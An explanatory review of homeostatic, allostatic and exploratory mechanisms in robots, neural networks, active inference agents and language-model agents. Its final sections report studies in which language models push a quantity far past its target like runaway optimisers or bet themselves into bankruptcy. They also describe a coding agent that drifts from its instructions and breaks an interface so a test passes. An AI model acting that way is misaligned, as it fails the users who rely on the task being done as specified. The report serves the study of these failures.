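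Ashby's own remedy is a system made of many small ultrastable systems that affect one another only some of the time. He argues that if only *k* of its *N* variables are active at once, the whole is about as hard to stabilise as a system with *k* variables. This would explain how a large brain could adapt in a reasonable time, if its problems involve only a few variables at once.

Later simulations kept the basic design. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, put the unmodified homeostat into a simulated robot and found that it took longer when units were added. Pitonakova describes a controller whose cells make small random changes to their connections when they become unstable. Small changes let a controller that almost works keep most of what it has, whereas a homeostat's switch replaces one set of values with an unrelated one.

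### A robot with its eyes swapped

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) applied the idea to a simulated robot that drives towards lights. A small neural network controls the robot. Each cell in the network has bounds on its activity, and its connections change only while its activity is outside those bounds.

Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections and the rules for changing them. The algorithm tests a population of controllers, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of them. It selected robots for both reaching a long series of lights and keeping their cells within bounds.

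He then swapped the left and right light sensors, so a robot that steered towards its brighter side would now tend to steer away from the light. No robot had met this problem during evolution. In some of the evolved robots, the swap pushed cells out of bounds, their connections changed, and by the time the cells had settled the robots were driving towards lights again (summarised in Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007, *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*).

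Only some of the robots recovered, because recovery depends on a connection between the two abilities that evolution rewarded, reaching the light and keeping the cells within bounds. When a robot with this connection stops reaching the light, its cells go out of bounds, and they settle again when it gets back to the light. Evolution can also produce a robot that has both abilities without the connection. Its cells might stay within bounds while it drives the wrong way, so that nothing triggers a repair, or they might go out of bounds and then settle while it is still going the wrong way.

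Such a recovery can take much longer than the task itself. In a follow-up experiment, described in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese evolved a robot with a network of only three cells to find a light within 250 seconds, and swapped its sensors back and forth every 250 seconds. When they first swapped the sensors, the robot mostly turned on the spot and hardly approached the light. Its performance with swapped sensors improved over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, half of which it spent with the sensors swapped.

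After adapting, the robot reached the light with either sensor arrangement, and its cells stayed within bounds when the sensors switched. Santos and colleagues conclude that the robot could switch between two arrangements it had already learned without its cells going out of bounds. The robot did better than the homeostat usually does, because it kept its old skill while learning the new one.

However, the sensor swap was not new to this robot, because it also happened during evolution. Santos and colleagues even rewarded robots with swapped sensors for performing badly and letting their internal variables go out of bounds in the first half of their lives, and for performing well in the second half. The internal trigger worked at the right time because the researchers had selected robots in which it would. Di Paolo's experiment is better evidence that such a trigger can help with something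 new, even though only some of his robots recovered.

### Limits that do not matter to the robot

Di Paolo and Iizuka used the same method to study how a robot comes to prefer one goal over another. Their robot could approach two kinds of light, A and B, and had two ranges of cell activity in which its connections stayed fixed. They evolved it to stay in one range while approaching A and in the other while approaching B. In one test, they presented both lights a hundred times in random positions. The robot went to B the first 25 times, then to A about 35 times, and then switched again.

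These switches depended on both the robot's internal state and where the lights were, and nobody scheduled them. This is a form of reprioritising, since evolution had already given the robot both goals. But neither light recharged the robot or benefited it in any other way, so its preference was more like a habit than a response to a need.

Di Paolo and Iizuka make a related criticism themselves. They call the fixed ranges "rather arbitrary", and note that only the robot's evolutionary history connects them with light. A cell that leaves its range does the robot no physical harm. In an animal the connection is tighter, because the food it looks for also keeps it alive. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, describe this research as an attempt to build robots with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour as a substitute for a metabolism.

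Placing a variable inside an agent is not enough to make the variable the agent's own. To show this, Di Paolo and Iizuka built an agent that catches falling circles or diamonds, depending on a signal. They added a small circuit whose rhythm, together with what the agent sees, sets the signal. With this circuit the agent appears to choose its own goals, but they observe that the circuit could just as well be in another room, operating the agent by remote control.

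This criticism also applies to the survey robot's battery rules, but less strongly. Its designers could have chosen a threshold other than 20 percent, but they did not decide that a flat battery stops the robot or that sunlight charges it. If the robot finds a new way to charge, doing so directly removes the cause of the alarm, without evolution having to connect the behaviour to the alarm.

### A network that adjusts its own learning rate

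In *Need is All You Need*, Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven similarly object that earlier homeostatic robots kept arbitrary values within a range while their own operation was never at risk. They wanted a network whose mistakes would affect its ability to think, so they let the digits it classifies alter its learning rate, which determines how far each example changes its connections.

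At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network decides whether to change the rate:

1. The network classifies the current image. If it labels the digit 5 or above, it considers raising its learning rate by a fixed step. If it labels it 4 or below, it considers lowering the rate by the same step.
2. It simulates both options on the last hundred or so images, training once at the present rate and once at the new one.
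3. It adopts the new rate if that gave more accurate classifications.

To create concept shift, the researchers picked two of the ten digits at random and swapped their labels. After a swap of zero and nine, for example, the correct answer for a picture of a 0 was "nine". The swap also reversed the picture's effect on the learning rate. At the highest rate of change, a swap occurred every hundred images, so each digit kept its label for about 500 images on average, and only about 50 of those showed that digit.

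They compared the homeostatic network with two others, one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random. All three started at a rate of 0.005, and the researchers ran each condition 20 times. They used handwritten digits and a similar set of clothing images:

- With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate.
- Up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data, the homeostatic network was only slightly worse than the constant one.
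- At 500 swaps per pass, the constant network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. This was its greatest advantage.

When periods of stable labels alternated with periods of changing labels, the homeostatic network had the best average accuracy. It raised its learning rate quickly when the labels began to change, but lowered it slowly once they stabilised. By the end, this slow decrease may have reduced its accuracy in the stable periods.

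Neither rival was a network that simply learns faster, so the advantage may have nothing to do with vulnerability or need. The researchers did not test a network with a constant learning rate set to the higher level at which the homeostatic network's rate levelled off, or one trained with Adam, a widely used method that adapts the size of learning steps.

Man, Damasio and Neven write that a network that misidentifies an object may also be wrong about how the object will affect it, but their published pseudocode doesn't allow this. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, it tests a higher learning rate and adopts that rate if the test goes well. The true digit has no effect on this decision. The classification therefore works much like a coin toss between trying a higher rate and trying a lower one, and all of the useful information comes from the test on recent images.

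A good control would replace the classification with an actual coin toss and keep the test. If that network did as well, the benefit would come from testing a change before adopting it. The random network in the experiment can't show whether this is so, because it changed its rate without any test.

The learning rate is also an unusual internal variable because it has no set point and no viability limits beyond which the network would break down. The closest equivalent to death would be a learning rate of zero, at which the network would stop learning, but the network lowers its rate only when a test on recent images favours a lower one.

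### A damaged robot that recovers without an alarm

Some robots can recover from unexpected damage without having to keep any internal variable within limits. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (*Nature*, 2015), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes a six-legged robot that learns to walk again after being damaged. Most of the computation happens before the damage, when a simulation of the intact robot produces a map of about 13,000 ways of walking and predicts the speed of each. These differ in how much of the time each leg touches the ground.

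When damage slows the robot down, it searches this map:

1. It tries a way of walking that the map predicts will be fast, and measures its actual speed.
2. If the result is disappointing, it lowers its expectations for that way of walking and for similar ones.
3. It tries another that now looks promising, and stops when it finds one at least 90 percent as fast as the best it still expects from the rest.

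The robot recovered in under two minutes from five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs, without having to diagnose what was wrong. The same method let a robotic arm cope with joints broken in 14 different ways, also without a diagnosis.

The robot starts its search when it walks more slowly, much as the homeostat starts one when its magnet swings, but walking speed is an externally specified objective. A homeostat learns from a failed trial only that it failed, whereas the damaged robot uses one bad result to lower its performance estimates for hundreds of similar ways of walking. The robot recovers quickly because it generalises in this way, and adding a drive or a viability limit would not obviously have sped up its recovery.

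The map also limits what the robot can do. If none of its 13,000 ways of walking works on the damaged body, the search can only find the least bad one. Someone also had to decide that the robot should keep measuring its speed after it left the laboratory. Di Paolo's robot had no such measurement during its lifetime, only the activity of its own cells. An internal variable can replace a measurement of success that is no longer available, but it has to leave its limits when the robot fails at the task, and in some of Di Paolo's robots it apparently did not.

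The survey robot's designers could have it detect the dust by counting its photographs and starting a search when the number fell, or by monitoring its charging rate. The charging rate would give an earlier warning, because charging slows on the first dusty afternoon, while the robot might keep photographing at its normal pace for days on its remaining charge. A drop in the charging rate also points to a power problem, whereas a fall in photographs could have many causes.

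With either signal, the robot would face the same search. It might store a map of parking places and angles, with the charge it expects from each, and update the map with the results. If the map included parking on a steep slope, where dust slides off the panels, the robot could recover even if it had no model of dust. If its designers had simulated parking only on level ground, it would try one flat spot after another until its battery ran out.

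## Anticipating needs and choosing what to learn

Ashby's homeostat does nothing until a magnet swings past its limit. A robot in a desert that waits until its battery is below a limit may have too little charge left to search for a way to recharge. It would do better to predict the shortage, or to practise other ways of charging while its battery is still full.

### A forecast of threats

Candia-Rivera describes his allostatic module as an artificial "gut feeling". Its output is a number, *g*, that forecasts how much trouble the agent's internal variables are heading for:

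*g*ₜ = E[Σₖ γᵏ *w* · φ(*v*ₜ₊ₖ, *ŝ*ₜ₊ₖ, *â*ₜ₊ₖ)], with *k* running from 0 to H

The agent calculates it as follows:

1. It predicts the next H steps under its present policy, including its actions *â*, the external states *ŝ* and its own internal variables *v*.
2. For each step, the function φ turns these predictions into warning indicators, such as how close a variable is to its viability limit or how fast prediction errors are growing.
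3. It multiplies each indicator by a weight *w* that the designer fixed beforehand.
4. It adds up the results, with later steps counting for less, and averages over the futures it considers possible.

Suppose it is dusk and the survey robot has 60 percent charge. It uses 4 percentage points an hour overnight, so it will have 12 percent left at dawn, twelve hours later. If it first drives to one more site, it will use another 8 points and shut down about a quarter of an hour before dawn. The rule about parking in the sun at 20 percent doesn't help, because the robot reaches that level in the middle of the night.

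In this example, the only indicator is 0 at 20 percent charge or more and rises linearly to 1 at the viability limit of 5 percent. With a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, *g* is 0.23 if the robot stays and 0.82 if it drives. The robot can therefore use the forecast to tell the two plans apart while its battery is still more than half full.

Candia-Rivera uses *g* to change how the agent pursues its existing objective, for example by altering how much it explores, how much risk it accepts or which actions it may take. The robot's designers could forbid night drives whenever *g* is above 0.5. Candia-Rivera does not make *g* itself the objective, and a robot that only minimised *g* would have no reason to survey anything.

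They would have to choose that threshold well, along with everything else in the formula. If the discount factor were 0.5 per hour, *g* would be below 0.002 for both plans. If the forecast covered only six hours, *g* would be zero for both. The definition is also circular. It gives one value of *g* for the agent's present policy, so a robot that intends to drive gets 0.82, becomes cautious and decides to stay. Then *g* falls to 0.23, and the reason for caution disappears. To avoid setting off again, the robot has to compare forecasts for several plans.

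Ordinary reinforcement learning can also prepare an agent for the night, since the value it learns for driving at dusk would include the reward it loses by shutting down. Candia-Rivera acknowledges that such agents anticipate, but argues that *g* differs because uncertainty and errors count only if they threaten the agent's viability. Another plausible advantage is speed, because a forecast changes as soon as the robot's model includes longer nights, whereas a learned value changes only after more experience.

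The robot can forecast nightfall more easily than dust, because its model predicts charging at the usual rate. However, if prediction errors are among the indicators, *g* will rise after a few afternoons of less charging than predicted, perhaps long before the battery runs low. This would help the robot notice the problem but not find its cause.

*g* also does not determine whether the robot should become more cautious or explore more, and neither does Candia-Rivera's exploration setting τ. He lists excessive avoidance and indecision among the ways the module could fail.

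### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference is a more ambitious theory of anticipation. *Active inference and learning* starts from the premise that everything minimises a quantity called variational free energy. The designer of an active inference agent gives it a model of the world in which the states it should be in are the most probable. The agent has no separate reward. "Expecting" a state means only that the model assigns it a high probability.

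The expected states can be internal. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* describes a bacterium as having expectations, set by evolution, about its own energy and chemical content. A departure from these expectations counts as surprising. The survey robot could likewise have a model in which a charge near 70 percent is highly probable.

Free energy combines surprise with error. If *o* is what the agent observes and *x* is everything it has to infer, then

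F = KL[Q(*x*) ‖ P(*x* | *o*)] − ln P(*o*)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. Here it measures how far the agent's current estimate, Q(*x*), is from the best estimate its model allows after the observation. The other part, −ln P(*o*), is the surprise. If the robot's model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reading near 70 percent and 0.01 to a reading below 10 percent, the surprises are 0.7 and 4.6.

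Better estimates reduce the KL part, but they can't make a low battery reading less surprising. For that, the robot has to act, and it chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy:

G = KL[Q(*o*) ‖ P(*o*)] + E[H(*o* | *s*)]

- **Risk**, KL[Q(*o*) ‖ P(*o*)], is how far the observations the agent predicts are from the ones it prefers.
- **Ambiguity**, E[H(*o* | *s*)], is how uncertain its observations would still be if it knew the true state *s*. It is high when the agent's instruments are unreliable.

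Suppose the robot's model assigns a preference of 0.9 to a good charge reading at dawn and 0.1 to a low one. The robot can spend the night on an exposed ridge, where the cold makes its gauge misread one time in five, or in a sheltered hollow, where the gauge always works.

| Parking place | Chance of a good charge | Chance of a good reading | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 90% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
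| Hollow | 70% | 70% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The robot picks the hollow, accepting a lower chance of being charged so that it can know whether it is. Its designers could prevent this by making it prefer good readings more strongly, but in this example its preferences would have to make a good reading about 700,000 times as probable as a low one. Active inference puts safety and information on a single scale, but the designer still decides how much safety counts when setting the preferences.

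Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, divide expected free energy differently, into *instrumental value* and *epistemic value*. Instrumental value is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Epistemic value is the information the agent expects to gain, which can be about the present state of the world or about what its own actions do. Minimising expected free energy maximises the sum of the two values.

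### A bacterium that learns to climb

Kiverstein and colleagues offer Tschantz and colleagues' main experiment as a proof of concept. It simulates chemotaxis, in which a bacterium moves towards a chemical such as food. The simulated bacterium can tell only whether it is facing towards or away from the source. It can run, which moves it forward one unit, or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. A good strategy is to run when facing the source and tumble otherwise, but the bacterium starts with a random model of what running and tumbling do.

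Its designers built in a preference for facing the source. They compared four ways of choosing actions while it learned:

- by instrumental value alone;
- by epistemic value alone;
- by expected free energy, which combines the two;
- at random.

Tschantz and colleagues then placed each agent 400 units from the source and let it move for 1,000 steps without further learning. All the agents chose their actions by expected free energy in this test, so any difference had to come from the models they had learned. The researchers averaged the results over 300 models for each method and length of training.

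Agents trained with expected free energy needed the fewest steps to learn a good model. Those trained on instrumental value alone hardly improved. After 4,000 training steps, 36 percent of them failed to get 50 units closer to the source, while every agent trained by the other methods succeeded. Extending training to 10,000 steps didn't help.

One agent's model wrongly implied that tumbling was the better way to stay facing the source, so the agent kept tumbling and never tried the run that would have corrected its model. The researchers call this failure a "bad bootstrap". Another agent with a similarly bad model, which chose actions by expected free energy, also tumbled for about 900 steps. But it had less and less to learn from tumbling, so running eventually became more attractive. It ran, found that running worked, and kept running.

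The dusty robot is in a similar position. It parks in the sun every day because nothing else looks better. If it also valued information, parking there would become less appealing with repetition, and the robot would try something else even without knowing what was wrong.

Several features of the simulation made this easier, though. The agent had only two actions, and 900 wasted steps did it no harm because it had no energy to lose. Its preference was for an external condition, the direction of the source, and it had no internal variable to keep within limits. Its sensors were perfectly reliable, so ambiguity played no part. The result supports mixing exploration with goal-seeking, but it isn't evidence that internal needs improve the mixture. Even random exploration was enough to avoid the trap.

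The agents that used expected free energy also learned less accurate models than agents that acted at random. They learned mainly about running towards the source, and when the researchers reversed their preference, they learned mainly about running away from it. This saved time, but an agent that learns only what serves its current preferences may lack the knowledge it needs in a new context.

### Pendulums, history and symmetry

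The free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, applies to so many systems that it may explain little about agents. For example, two pendulums hanging from the same beam come to swing in step. One can describe each as inferring the other's motion and minimising free energy, even though pendulums have no needs.

Kiverstein and colleagues accept this and call what the pendulums do "mere active inference". They argue that adaptive active inference also requires choosing between sequences of actions by their expected future free energy, which a pendulum can't do. The distinction is useful, but it means that planning and preferences separate agents from pendulums, and free energy alone does not. It also makes real bacteria hard to classify. According to *Born to act*, a bacterium's receptors drive its motor directly, so it responds automatically and cannot defer an action. On that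 account, the simulated bacterium plans but the living one does not, although Kiverstein and colleagues treat chemotaxis as a standard example of adaptivity.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also object that the theory describes systems that keep returning to the same set of states and so forget their history. Living things change permanently, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or a person learns to use a tool. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that balances exploring with pursuing its goals never settles for long in one pattern, and that any system that learns a model retains the effects of its past. The simulated bacteria support this reply to some extent, since some became stuck because of what they happened to learn early on. But those agents only adjusted probabilities among states and actions that the designers had listed. The critics mean changes to the list itself,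 and Kiverstein and colleagues say that formal models of the kind they propose have yet to be built.

Aguilera and colleagues examined simple linear systems subject to random noise and found that the free energy account applies only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. But an agent needs an asymmetrical relation, because it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, as when it looks for food before it runs short. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the theory is an idealisation, which a system can violate for a while and still fit on average. But they agree that adaptation happens during abrupt transitions, which a description that fits only on average may miss.

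These objections matter less when active inference is used as an engineering method. A programmer can make a robot choose actions by expected free energy whether or not the same mathematics describes living things. The practical difficulty is that the robot needs actions to evaluate, and in most active inference models so far, the designers specified these beforehand.

### Practising what improves fastest

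An agent can also acquire a wide range of skills to prepare for needs it can't foresee. Some agents generate their own goals and practise them. Researchers call these agents autotelic, and Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed work on them in 2022. An agent can generate far more goals than it has time to practise, so it needs a way to choose among them.

One common choice is the goal on which it is improving fastest. Learning progress is the increase in the agent's probability of success on a goal after *k* more rounds of training:

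learning progress = *p*ₜ₊ₖ − *p*ₜ

The agent can't observe its future success, so it uses its recent improvement as an estimate. Many systems ignore the sign and use absolute learning progress, which makes the agent return to skills it is losing as well. Here is how the survey robot might divide its practice:

| Skill | Earlier success | Present success | Absolute progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
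| Parking on level ground | 98% | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| Climbing a loose slope | 30% | 45% | 0.15 | 60% |
| Crossing soft sand | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 40% |
| Driving up a cliff | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The robot spends no time on what it has mastered or on what it can't do. An agent that looked only for novelty might keep returning to the cliff because each fall was different.

An agent with very many goals can't measure its success on each one often enough. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) has a language model predict the agent's success from the text of a goal. If the agent has learned to grow carrots, the predictor can also raise its estimate for tomatoes. The predictor trains on the outcomes of the last 5,000 attempts, and the system calculates absolute progress by comparing its current predictions with those of an older copy.

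The researchers tested this in Little-Zoo, a small world described entirely in text. The agent, a language model with 248 million parameters, can grasp objects or grow plants and animals. To grow a lion, it has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the herbivore to the lion cub, which takes at least ten actions. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible.

Each training run used about 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts. Eighty percent of the goals were impossible, and only 0.1 percent, around 25, involved growing a carnivore. Gaven and colleagues repeated each run eight times and compared four ways of choosing goals:

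- choosing uniformly at random;
- measuring progress on each goal separately;
- measuring progress on groups of similar goals that an expert had defined;
- using MAGELLAN's predictions.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90 percent success in every category. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that treated each goal separately and 0.09 for the expert groups. MAGELLAN's error was larger for carnivores, at 0.30.

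The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was just learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar and the agent kept practising them, doing about as well as with the expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN lacked this advantage, and the expert groups led to new skills sooner. The expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, so the agent could easily avoid them. This suggests that it is still valuable for a person to point out which goals aren't worth trying.

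Autotelic agents are meant to form new subgoals, the second grade of goal adaptation. MAGELLAN does only part of this. The agent decided for itself when to practise growing lions, as a way to become more capable overall, but its designers had written every goal on its list and the test for success. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

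If dust cut the robot's success at charging fully by evening from 95 to 30 percent, the absolute progress of 0.65 would immediately put charging at the top of the list for practice. If success then stayed at 30 percent, measured progress would drop to zero and the robot would turn to something else as its battery ran down. A homeostatic drive, by contrast, grows as the shortage gets worse.

### Weighing stability, anticipation and exploration

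This is a good argument for combining the mechanisms. Candia-Rivera would have his enactive module value an action for what it teaches the agent about its own internal variables as well as about the world. A drive up an unfamiliar slope might then be worthwhile because it shows how the slope affects charging. He joins this module to the other two in one rule for choosing an action:

π* = arg maxₐ [*w*_H R_H + *w*_A R_A + *w*_E R_E]

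R_H, R_A and R_E are the rewards that the homeostatic, allostatic and enactive modules give to action *a*. The weights add up to 1 and change with the agent's distance from its limits, the threats it predicts and its uncertainty. Stability should dominate when the agent is in danger, and exploration when it is safe.

The text around the formula makes a stronger promise. It describes the homeostatic limits as "hard" and says that the agent prioritises stability regardless of the pressure to explore. But a weighted sum can't guarantee this, just as subtracting a homeostatic cost from the task reward couldn't. Suppose the robot has 8 percent charge and the weights are 0.80 for stability, 0.15 for anticipation and 0.05 for exploration:

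| Action | R_H | R_A | R_E | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park in the sun | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Explore a canyon | −1 | −1 | 25 | 0.30 |

The robot drives into the canyon with an almost empty battery because it can learn so much there. Candia-Rivera would reduce the exploration reward according to the predicted danger, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Capping R_E at 1 would prevent it in this case, since the canyon would then score −0.90. To rule it out in every case, the agent must discard unsafe actions before it computes any scores.

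Discarding them would be right at dusk, when the robot has a safe alternative. But under the dust, every action the robot knows may lead to a flat battery. A strict rule would forbid every action, or allow only the familiar one that is slowly failing. The robot's best chance might be a risky drive to a steep slope, which a weighted sum could permit. Designers would therefore have to decide when the robot may break a hard limit, since the formula does not specify this.

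The rule also leaves the role of *g* unclear. Candia-Rivera introduces it as a signal that adjusts behaviour without being an objective, yet R_A is part of the sum that the agent maximises. The rule also has no separate term for the task. The robot's photographs presumably count within R_H, since his homeostatic reward is the task reward minus a cost. If so, putting a large weight on stability would also put a large weight on photography.

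### What would count against the combination

Candia-Rivera proposes an ablation test, which removes modules from the agent, to check his prediction that they achieve more together than their separate effects would add up to. Suppose researchers score agents from 0 to 100 for how well they keep working and learning while conditions change, with these invented results:

| Modules | Score |
|---|---|
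| None | 40 |
| Homeostatic | 50 |
| Allostatic | 46 |
| Enactive | 44 |
| Homeostatic and allostatic | 58 |
| Homeostatic and enactive | 56 |
| Allostatic and enactive | 52 |

On their own, the modules add 10, 6 and 4 points, so simple addition predicts 60 for the full agent. Each pair also does 2 points better than its members' separate gains would suggest, which raises the prediction to 66. The score of the full agent could then mean several things:

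- At 58 or below, it does no better than the best pair, so completing the set was not worthwhile.
- At 60, it beats every reduced version, but only by the sum of the separate gains. This would refute the claim that integration has a special benefit, even though each module is useful.
- At 66, some modules help each other in pairs, but the three together add nothing further.
- Well above 66, the combination achieves something that the pairs do not explain.

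The researchers would have to choose the scale beforehand, because it can create or hide such an effect. Suppose an agent with no modules breaks down 80 times, and each of three modules independently halves the number of breakdowns. Adding the modules one at a time reduces breakdowns to 40, then 20, then 10. The full agent avoids 70 breakdowns, fewer than the 120 expected from adding up the 40 that each module would prevent alone, so the modules seem to interfere with one another even though they do not. This apparent interference disappears if the researchers instead measure the proportion of remaining breakdowns that each added module prevents, which is always half.

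The choice of disturbances matters just as much. Candia-Rivera suggests sudden loads on the motors, noisy sensors, scarce resources and unexpected inputs. If the modules' designers also choose the disturbances, a high score may reflect the designers' foresight. Someone else should choose them and keep them secret until the designers have fixed every weight and limit.

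## Language-model agents with needs or regulatory loops

The designers of a homeostatic agent build its internal variables into its reward or controller. With a language model, they can use an easier method: describe an internal variable in the prompt and ask the model to regulate it. If the survey robot ran on a language model, each prompt could include "battery 34 percent, target 70 percent" alongside the latest pictures. The model was probably trained on a lot of text about solar panels and might even identify dust as a possible cause of the low charge. But it would also have to keep responding sensibly to the battery level after hundreds of similar readings.

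### Keeping two quantities on target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with tasks that a few lines of ordinary code could solve. In the basic version, the prompt tells the model that it lives in a simulation and gives it readings of a quantity inside its body. At each step, the model replies with the number of potatoes it will eat. Eating raises the quantity, and random fluctuations raise or lower it. The model also receives a reward, reported as text, which falls when the quantity is too far above or below its target.

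The best policy is to eat enough to make up the shortfall when the quantity is below its target, and otherwise to eat nothing. A harder version has two independent quantities, A and B, each with a target of 100. Each run lasts 100 steps. The model can see the full history, although it only needs the latest readings. The researchers ran each task ten times with each of two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

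Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, both models had runs in which they pushed one far above its target. Here are some steps from one of GPT-4o mini's runs, with B's level given as its distance from the target:

| Step | B before | Amount given to B | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 2 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
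| 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 32 | 309 | 20 | 327 |
| 35 | 381 | 35 | 418 |
| 99 | 10,657 | 325 | 10,984 |

The model starts fairly well. At steps 4 and 6 it gives B exactly what B lacks, and at step 7, when B is above its target, it waits. At step 8 it feeds B although B already has too much, and it keeps making this mistake. From step 31 it raises the amount by five nearly every time it feeds B. Yet at step 100 it gives A exactly the 6 units that A lacks and gives B nothing, so it can evidently still do the task.

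In another run, GPT-4o mini did well until step 42 and then let B climb to 227 above its target. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave either 0 or 7 units, even when B was only 1 unit short. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models have trouble doing nothing. The models could wait when regulating one quantity, but often failed to when regulating two.

The paper gives no failure rates. Some runs succeeded throughout, and many went well for tens of steps before failing. Failures began at different times and affected different quantities, so the researchers read the logs by hand and published selected examples. These show that the models can fail in this way, but not how often. The February 2026 revision covers the same two models, both now far behind the best, so it doesn't show whether current models have the problem.

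Vending-Bench (2025), cited by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, provides some evidence about slightly stronger models in a more realistic task. In it, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that broke down, for instance because it forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filling up. BioBlue's failures also began long before the window was full.

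### Maximising or repeating

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one quantity without limit. Their best evidence is a task with no targets, where the model divides up to ten units per step between two objectives, A and B. Each further unit of an objective adds less reward than the last, so the best strategy is to keep the two roughly balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to A from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. In another, GPT-4o mini did much the same with B, finishing with 125 units of A and 1,105 of B, even though the prompt explicitly recommended balance. The recommendation helped but did not prevent every failure.

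One explanation from Pihlakas and Kuriakose is that training may have taught models to add objectives together at a fixed rate. If every unit is worth one point, ten units of A are worth as much as five units each of A and B, so the model has no reason to balance them. If each objective is instead worth the square root of its amount, ten units of A are worth about 3.2 points, while five of each are worth about 4.5. They therefore recommend training models with the second kind of reward. A homeostatic agent's squared drive has a similar effect because it gives the largest reward for correcting the largest deviation. Nobody has tested whether such training would prevent these failures.

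Another of the paper's explanations is that the models copy their own recent actions. This fits the details better, since the numbers in two of the runs look like a continued series. In the task with two targets, the supply of food is unlimited and the model may ask for any whole number. An agent maximizing B could have asked for a billion units at once, but GPT-4o mini asked for 15, then 20, then 25. When it divided ten units between two objectives, it gave A 5, then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and then stayed at 0 because it could go no lower.

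GPT-4o mini also failed by taking too little in a task where it harvested food from a stock that regrows. The prompt asked it to avoid large variations. By the end of one run, the stock returned to 20 units after every harvest, even when the model took 4, but the model kept repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4. A steady 4 would have brought in a third more food, so the failure came from repetition rather than greed.

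Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, adds that the runaway behaviour continued after the rewards turned negative, so if the models were maximising something, it wasn't the reward. To help separate the two explanations, he proposes hiding the history and showing the model only the current readings. If the escalation stopped, repetition would be the likely cause. If it continued, the model might be maximising, or it might infer from a very high reading that it was supposed to raise the reading further. The proposal is a research plan without results.

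Pihlakas and colleagues report that models usually do not recover once they start to fail. This is partly due to the simulation, which gives the model no way to lower a quantity. In the published examples, random fluctuations reduce a quantity by at most 7 units per step. From 10,978 units above its target, B would need more than 1,500 steps to return, even if it fell by 7 units every step. The failure still matters for self-regulation because the model could have stopped feeding B at any time and did not.

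### When the resource can run out

An agent has more reason to be careful with a quantity that can run out than with one that only drifts from a target. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), by Seungpil Lee, Donghyeon Shin and colleagues, which Pihlakas and colleagues cite, had language models play slot machines, where they could run out of money. The models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes.

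The models protected their money less well when they had more say over their goals, which is discouraging for goal adaptation. But some of the increase in bankruptcies may come from bet size alone. A player with $100 can go bankrupt in two rounds by betting $50 each time, but it takes at least ten rounds at $10 each. Testing whether choosing a target does any harm would require allowing the same range of bets with and without that choice.

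When an experiment tells a language model that it is running out of something, the model may do what a character in that position would do, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about hunger, debt and survival. One way to check is to keep the numbers but change the story, for example by describing A and B as stocks of paint in a warehouse, with the same targets and fluctuations. If the model did equally well, the language of needs would not be improving its performance. If it took more risks as a starving creature than as a warehouse manager with identical readings, it would be responding to the story.

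### Holding a goal and revising it

A language-model agent can also regulate its goal to keep it within limits. Over a long task, an agent may drift from its instructions, which researchers call "goal drift". Further training on long tasks could reduce it, but according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this training is expensive and can overfit the model to its training environment.

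Wang and colleagues treat goal drift as a failure of homeostasis. An agent's context fills up with test results, error messages and half-finished plans, and the original instructions become a smaller and smaller part of it. For example, a company might ask a coding agent to speed up a software library without changing how other programs call it. After a few hundred edits, the agent changes how one function is called because this makes the current test pass. Each edit looks reasonable, but programs that call that function no longer work.

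For the coding agent, their fast inner loop and slow outer loop would work like this:

1. Every 20 to 50 steps, the surrounding software adds a record to the model's context. It contains the original specification, the finished and unfinished items, and any requirements that the code currently violates.
2. The agent uses this record to correct its course. This is the inner loop.
3. If the list of violations doesn't get shorter over several records in a row, the outer loop takes over. It reformulates the goal or asks a human.

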